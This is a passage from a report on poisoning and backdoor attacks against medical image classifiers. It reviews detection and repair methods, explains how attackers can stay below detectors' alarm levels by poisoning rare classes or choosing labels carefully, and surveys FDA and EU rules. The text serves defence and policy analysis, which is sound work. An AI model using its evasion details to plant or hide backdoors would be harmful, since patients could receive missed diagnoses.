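| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the chest X-rays, the combined detector scored at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images and the combined detector did little better than guessing.

The second column suggests why. All 5,000 poisoned images received the same label, so they made up half of a class that also contained 5,000 genuine images. Neither group was small enough to fall under the 35% limit. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the study did not examine the groups that the limit suppressed.

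Judging by its formula, the spectral score may have failed because the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned tiles when poison makes up half of a class. In the example with a distance of 10, every tile, clean or poisoned, is then 5 units from the average and scores 25. The 35% limit can't explain this failure, since the spectral score doesn't use it, and the study offers no other cause.

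The ranking rule also lowers the spectral results. Even if the poisoned images filled the top half of their class, the top half of every clean class would have the same ranks, which would limit the AUROC to about 0.78. On the X-rays, the measured values almost exactly match what perfect detection within the poisoned class would give, so the decline from 0.986 to 0.894 is weak evidence of how well the method separates poisoned from clean images.

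An attacker doesn't need to poison half of a common class, and a developer might notice that the class had doubled in size. Rare diseases are more exposed because they have fewer images. If a training set of 100,000 images includes 100 of a rare cancer, 100 poisoned images added to that class would make up half of it at a poisoning rate of only 0.1%.

### Auditing labels

Both methods use features from a network trained on the suspect data. Training moves the features of each mislabelled image towards those of the class on its label, which hides the error.

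Dey and Islam measured this effect in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026). They used the label-only attack of Jha and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 3% of the labels changed. One of their tests finds the 20 images whose features are most similar to a given image's and counts how many have a different label. Where the attack made the network mistake dogs for cats, this test had an AUROC of 0.546 on features from the poisoned network. The AUROC was 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a general image model trained without labels, and 0.995 on features from the same network trained on correct labels. A defender would not have the correct labels, but the result shows that learning the false ones had ruined the features.

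Their best audit compared each image with the average DINOv2 features of every class and checked whether another class fitted better than the labelled one. The table compares it with SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures that uses the poisoned network's features. In each case they deleted the suspicious images and trained a new network.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted, of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
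|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks taken for deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks taken for deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks taken for deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs taken for cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs taken for cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs taken for cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit is weaker when the two classes look alike. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog images that could be labelled "cat" without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours, but no truck images that could be labelled "deer" in the same way. Adjacent grades of the same cancer are probably more like the dogs and cats than the trucks and deer.

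A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dog and cat images, an established method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with the established method and 25.7% with the audit. The two measures can disagree because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, and only the top-ranked images are deleted.

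DINOv2 was trained on web images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam did not test medical scans. A pathology foundation model might serve the same purpose for tissue images, if it had not itself been poisoned.

### Starting from a few confirmed examples

Han and colleagues, also in October 2026, addressed clean-label poisoning, which label audits miss. Their method, SAGE, starts with a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. A separately trained network compares every other image with these examples. SAGE then estimates the chance that an image is poisoned as the share of examples that are poisoned, giving more weight to those most similar to the image. It deletes images whose estimated chance is at least 50%.

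Given two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each of three attacks that aim to get one chosen picture misclassified. Deleting the images it flagged reduced the attacks' success to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean, but the deletions made up less than 2% of the data. Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove, with success rates falling from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

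The clean examples had to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose these examples at random, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 when each class was equally represented. A hospital would therefore need confirmed images of its rarest cancers.

Finding the first poisoned examples may be the hardest part. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, an expert who chose images at random would have to examine about 8,000 to find two, even with perfect judgement. SAGE is more useful after an investigation has caught part of an attack. Han and colleagues warn that it may work less well on medical images.

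### Separating poison during training

Networks often learn a backdoor sooner than the real task, because every poisoned example reinforces the same rule. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use this to find poisoned images without any trusted data. They train a network to have as strong a backdoor as possible. Over several rounds, they train it on the images it fits most easily and make it unlearn the others. The network then fits poisoned images far better than clean ones, so a low loss marks an image as suspicious.

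This defense removed 99.7% of the poisoned images on average against six attacks on CIFAR-10, and a newly trained network had an attack success rate below 2%. With the larger of two network designs, about a third of the removed images were clean.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend against backdoors without deleting any data. They add a small side branch to the network, which learns the trigger first, and use extra loss terms to keep the main branch from learning it too. They discard the side branch after training. With this defence, the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%.

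Nearly all of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, far above the 0.4% to 2.8% used in the medical attacks. With fewer poisoned examples, a backdoor may not be the easiest pattern for a model to learn. A cue that no attacker planted, such as a faint line left by a scanner, might be easier.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a developer screens a million images, 250 of them poisoned, with a detector that flags 99% of poisoned images and 1% of clean ones. The detector correctly flags about 248 images and wrongly flags about 10,000, so only about one in 41 flagged images is poisoned.

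A pathologist who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 340 hours, or two months of full-time work. This review might expose false labels but not clean-label poisoning. To find clean-label poisoning, someone would have to fetch each glass slide, rescan it and compare the files, which takes far longer than two minutes.

The developer could instead delete every flagged image. This would remove 1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned images, probably too few for a backdoor. But these detectors flag unusual images, so they raise more false alarms on rare cancers. If the million images included 2,000 of a rare cancer and the detector flagged half of them, the model would lose 1,000 examples of that cancer. Those would be only a tenth of the false alarms, and overall accuracy would hardly change. A reasonable compromise is to delete flagged images from common classes and have a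 pathologist check those from rare ones, which here would take about 33 hours.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. In the study that combined the two detectors, five runs used CIFAR-10 with no poison. Clustering wrongly flagged 3.5% of the images in one run, 3.0% in another and none in the other three. At 3%, a clean set of a million images would produce 30,000 false alarms.

Records of where each image came from can make the search much easier. If 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 images, a clean hospital should have about 200 flags, give or take 14. If all 250 poisoned images came from one hospital, that hospital would have about 445. The developer could not tell which images were poisoned but would know which hospital's images to check first. Unusual staining or many rare cases could also raise a hospital's count, so a high count is a reason to investigate the hospital but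 not to accuse it. An attacker who could spread the poisoned images across many hospitals would avoid this check.

### Examining and repairing a finished model

A developer who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each class t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to it. The search minimises

average of L(w, (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, t) + λ · (size of m)

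Here Δ is the pattern, and the mask m sets how much of it covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The first term favors patches that change the model's answer, and λ sets the penalty for large patches. In a model that classifies nine tissue types, changing the answer to any of eight types might take a patch of several hundred pixels, while changing it to the ninth takes only ten, which would suggest a backdoor leading to the ninth.

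The method needs some clean images and full access to the model's parameters. It also relies on the trigger being small, so it may miss a faint change spread over the whole image, such as the frequency triggers used on medical images. A tumour classifier with two classes gives only two patch sizes to compare, which is too few to show that one is abnormal.

Reese and colleagues found that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, especially on larger models. The main alternative, searching the parameters for statistical oddities, is faster but much less effective on large, complex networks. Clean models can contain accidental triggers, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, so finding a small patch that works as a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

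Once developers have a likely trigger, they can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model further. Without one, they can try fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the rest. Zhu and colleagues tested fine-pruning with trusted images equal to 5% of the training data. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 21% and accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 85.6%.

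A backdoor that works one time in five is still dangerous because the attacker can use the trigger repeatedly. Pruning fails when the trigger depends on the same parts of the network as the real task. Trusted data is also expensive in medicine. For example, 5% of the CAMELYON tiles would be about 15,000 tiles with checked labels and a known history. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. If a developer still has the data, deleting the poisoned data and retraining is usually safer than repairing the model.

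### Checking inputs in use

A hospital can also check for triggers in the images it is about to classify. One method blends each image with several others and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction often changes for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same one. Other methods blur the image to destroy the trigger, but this loses tissue detail, as it does when blurring is used against evasion.

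One team in the programme trained a network to recognise triggered inputs from a classifier's internal activity. The training examples came from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors. In a later test, correcting the suspicious activity reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96%. With pruning, the attack success rate was 24% and clean accuracy was 71%. A hospital would struggle to copy the team's method because it would need a similar collection of pathology models with known backdoors.

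False alarms do less damage at this stage than when filtering training data. A wrongly flagged slide goes to a pathologist, who may have to read it anyway, whereas the model can't learn from a training image that was wrongly deleted. In a fingerprint reader or malware scanner, a false alarm locks out an owner or blocks a harmless file.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that looks for a particular statistical trace can fail when the attacker avoids leaving it. Dey and Islam let an attacker choose which labels to change while keeping each one below the alarm level of the class-average audit. On the dog and cat images, this audit found 1.4% of the changed labels, although it had been the best test against an ordinary attacker. The cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. Yet deleting the images flagged by one test or the other left similar attack success rates, 24% and 22%.

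Avoiding detection made the attack less effective. By Dey and Islam's figures, the careful attack would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence, compared with 95% for the original. Han and colleagues expect a similar trade-off for SAGE, though they have not tested it. An attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, but this might weaken each one.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they almost never tested against attackers who knew the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and clean-label attacks were rarely included. When the reviewers tested selected defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially. The high success rates reported in this field are therefore weak evidence of how well a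 defence would work in a hospital.

### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the prediction, whatever the attacker knows. One kind uses a fixed rule to split the training data into separate groups, for example 250, then trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example added to the data enters only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

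Suppose 160 models call a tile tumour and 90 call it normal. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 70 by two, so if each poisoned example affects only one model, the attacker needs 35 to force a tie. The verdict is safe against 34 poisoned examples, or 35 if ties go to tumour. If the attacker can alter existing images so that they move from one group to another, each alteration may affect two models, and the limit falls to about 17.

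The guarantee covers only poisoning, since a perturbation could still fool most of the models at once. It also covers far fewer poisoned examples than the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the language models.

The method lowers accuracy a lot because each model trains on so little data. With 250 groups, a model for PathMNIST would learn from about 360 images, or 40 for each tissue type. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method and reports that on CIFAR-10 the vote was right about 70% of the time with 50 models and about 56% with 250, while a single ordinary network exceeds 90%. Accuracy would fall most for rare diseases. If the data included 100 images of a rare cancer, at least 150 of the 250 models would train on none of them, so the majority could not vote for it.

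Developers could instead train one model per hospital and have the models vote. A dishonest hospital would then control only one vote, however many images it poisoned. With 50 hospitals, a 35 to 15 result would stay the same even if nine hospitals were dishonest. But each model would learn only one hospital's staining, and tissue classifiers already lose much of their accuracy at hospitals they have no data from.

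## What regulators and standards require

A developer can skip checking for poisoned data and still have a model that passes every ordinary test. Abtahi and colleagues write that no current regulation requires testing against attacks, and that reviewers mainly check overall accuracy before a product is sold. However, for US policy they rely mainly on two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents from 2021 and 2023, and the FDA has since published more specific ones.

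Suppose a company trains a tissue classifier on slides pooled from 50 hospitals, one of which has poisoned its slides. The classifier calls a tumour normal whenever a small pattern is present. Its accuracy on slides without the pattern is as high as expected, so the company suspects nothing.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA regulates software that helps diagnose cancer as a medical device. It regulates only a subset of health care AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It would not normally regulate an insurer's claims software, the most likely target for billing fraud.

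The binding rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023. It covers new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The maker must plan for flaws discovered after sale, list the device's software components, and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. The section doesn't mention machine learning.

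The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these duties. The guidance, final since February 2026, is not binding, so a maker may comply in another way. The FDA counts even a USB port as a possible internet connection, so the tissue classifier is covered. It also advises makers to assume that an intruder controls the hospital network and can alter the data sent over it. A maker following this advice would check that each image came from the scanner unchanged, which would block a perturbation added on the way. The poisoned slides would pass this check because a genuine hospital sent them. The FDA notes that cryptographic checks verify only that data is intact and do not show that it is valid.

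The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft, is the document that deals directly with attacks on models. It names data poisoning, evasion and backdoors among the risks. It suggests validating the data, looking for anomalies and checking file hashes to counter poisoning. For evasion, it suggests adversarial training and strict input checks, and reporting any accuracy lost. The minimum tests are fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

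The FDA put the final version on its fiscal year 2026 "B-list" of documents it will publish if resources permit, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The fiscal year ended on September 30, and on October 22 the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the text as a draft.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. The increase followed the draft guidance and the FDA's recognition of an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices. This is one firm's impression, but it suggests that some developers already have to explain how they guard against poisoning, even though the guidance is still a draft.

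An explanation is not a test, though. The table follows the backdoored classifier through the checks in the two FDA documents.

| Check | What it examines | Would it reveal the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance study | Accuracy on slides kept apart from training | No, because none carries the trigger |
| Results by hospital and scanner | Accuracy in each subgroup | Only if something like the trigger occurs naturally in one of them |
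| Fuzz testing | Faults after malformed input | Almost certainly not, because a wrong diagnosis is not a crash |
| Penetration testing | Ways to break in | Only if the testers also attack the model |
| List of software components | Known flaws in each component | No, because training slides are not software |
| Controls on training data | Validity, anomalies and file hashes | Possibly |
| Monitoring after sale | Changes in performance | Only if the attacker uses the trigger often |

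The controls on training data offer the best chance of catching poisoning, but the company decides how hard to look for it. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard because the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices allowed onto the market because they are similar to one already on sale, the usual route for AI devices. The subgroup results are more useful for finding accidental triggers than deliberate ones. If the classifier had learned to associate a faint line from one scanner with cancer, its errors might show up in the figures for that scanner.

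Poisoned data could also enter later, when the company retrains a clean classifier on new slides. FDA guidance finalized in August 2025 lets a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. If the approved plan only requires testing each new version for accuracy, a backdoored version will pass.

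Even when a change needs a new application, the review may be light. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA asks for less documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect security, and it lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone as an example. Retraining on poisoned slides seems to fit that description because it changes only the parameters. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but those would not include this undiscovered backdoor.

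### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a binding rule about these attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples.

The rule does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, with a second deadline in August 2028. The later deadline is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

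| System | High-risk? | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue classifier that helps to diagnose cancer | Yes, if device law requires an outside assessment, as it normally does for such software | August 2028 |
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | Yes, where the Act permits it | December 2, 2027 |
| Fingerprint reader that confirms its owner's identity | No, because the Act exempts systems that only verify a claimed identity | – |
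| Malware detector | Generally no, if its only purpose is cybersecurity | – |

Article 15 therefore does not cover most of the spoof and malware detectors that researchers have attacked. Systems sold before the deadline that applies to them are subject to the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, so a classifier that reached the market in July 2028 could remain exempt for years.

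The Act's treatment of medical devices may also change. Wery (2026) explains in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the 2026 deal was partly meant to remove double regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly.

If Article 15 does apply, the company behind the backdoored classifier would have to show an outside assessor what it did to prevent and detect poisoning, and under Article 10 it would have to document where its training data came from. But the Act doesn't prescribe a particular way to search for poisoning. A company could run activation clustering, find nothing, and present the result as evidence of compliance with the backdoor still in place. If the vendor had planted the backdoor itself, it would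 also be writing the documents that the assessor reads.

### Fingerprint readers and security software

The main standard for testing spoof detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from 2023. It specifies how to measure and report the error rates used in the LivDet competitions. Testers report APCER separately for each kind of spoof, which matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector catches every spoof of nine kinds but misses 90% of a tenth kind, its average error across the ten kinds is 9%.

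The standard covers attacks at the sensor, including physical adversarial spoofs. Testers don't have to use such a spoof, however, so a detector can get an excellent report without being tested against one. The standard doesn't cover images altered after they leave the sensor or the examination of training data. If a spoof detector had a backdoor like the tissue classifier's, the test would reveal it only if the laboratory happened to make a spoof with the trigger.

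ISO/IEC 30107-3 becomes a requirement only when a buyer, a law or a certification scheme refers to it, and it sets no pass mark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, uses it as the basis for the spoof tests in its biometric certification.

The most relevant law for security products is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027. It covers antivirus programs, intrusion detectors and biometric readers, but not medical devices. Makers must assess the risks, protect the integrity of programs and data, and not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A poisoned malware detector could meet that last condition if nobody had found its backdoor. Intrusion detectors need an outside assessment, but an antivirus maker that follows the official standards can assess its own product.

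One part of this law has applied since September 2026 and requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A company that discovered criminals using a backdoor in its detector would probably have to report it. Such reports could in time improve the sparse record of real attacks. The United States has no general equivalent for antivirus software.

### What the voluntary documents add

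Two voluntary documents describe the attacks in far more detail than any of these laws. One is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and gives regulators and developers a shared definition of "backdoor". It also discusses the limits of existing defences, which a company claiming to have solved the problem would need to address.

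MITRE's ATLAS, which also collects case studies of past attacks, resembles a checklist. It groups attackers' methods by their goal at each stage, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and lists countermeasures. One countermeasure is to test a model for backdoor triggers before using it, which goes further than the FDA's minimum tests.

Neither document is binding, but both can affect a binding process. The FDA recommends that makers submit a threat model that includes the protection against each attack. If the company with the tissue classifier based its threat model on ATLAS, it would list poisoned training data and have to say what it had done about it. If the company left that entry out, an FDA reviewer could use ATLAS to notice the omission.

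US law requires security processes that can reasonably include checks for these attacks, FDA reviewers have started to ask about poisoning, and EU law will require measures against it for some systems. The claim that no rule makes developers check is therefore too strong. But none of these rules requires developers to search for backdoors or sets a minimum level of resistance to evasion, so the narrower complaint that such testing isn't mandatory is correct.

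### Should adversarial testing be compulsory?

Abtahi and colleagues want testing against attacks to become a condition of approval. The main argument is that only regulators are well placed to make sure it happens. A hospital that buys the tissue classifier can't see the training slides and often can't see the parameters either. The company has both, but patients bear most of the harm from a missed cancer. A company that tests carefully also has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and requiring every company to test would remove that disadvantage.

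The FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, and advises device makers to ask how easily someone could exploit a weakness. By that standard, a backdoor that works 99% of the time is a serious flaw even if no hospital has reported one.

Cost is a more serious objection. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. Those figures cover compliance in general, so adversarial testing alone should cost less, unless a regulator demanded repeated retraining. The higher figure is about €800 per hospital when 50 hospitals share it. If only three hospitals buy a rare-cancer tool, it is about €13,500 each, and the maker might drop the product. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues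 that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly provided more time.

Tests also become less useful over time. A regulator may take years to agree on a standard, while researchers publish new attacks every month. Developers also learn to pass whatever test the standard contains.

Passing a compulsory backdoor scan may reassure people more than it should. Suppose one classifier in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scan catches 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 classifiers, it would wrongly flag about 50 and probably catch the one with the backdoor. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.04%, but a hospital might take the certificate as proof of safety and stop having pathologists check the results.

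These objections are weaker against a compulsory evasion test than against a compulsory backdoor scan. The developer has white-box access and can run projected gradient descent on the finished model at several stated values of ε, with little effort, and repeat the test after every update. Even an old attack is useful, because a model that fails against it is certainly weak, although passing does not prove that the model is robust. Regulators could treat the test as a minimum and require developers to publish the results, including how much any defence reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

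Testing the developer's checks for poisoning would make more sense than scanning the model. An outside team could add poisoned slides to a copy of the training data and count how many the developer finds, changing the attacks each year so that nobody can prepare for a fixed list. This would cost more than a scan, so regulators might reserve it for products that work without a pathologist. It would also give hospitals a figure they could interpret, such as the share of planted attacks caught. A developer that caught nearly all of them would probably have found the dishonest hospital's slides too, unless that hospital used a method the testers had not thought of.
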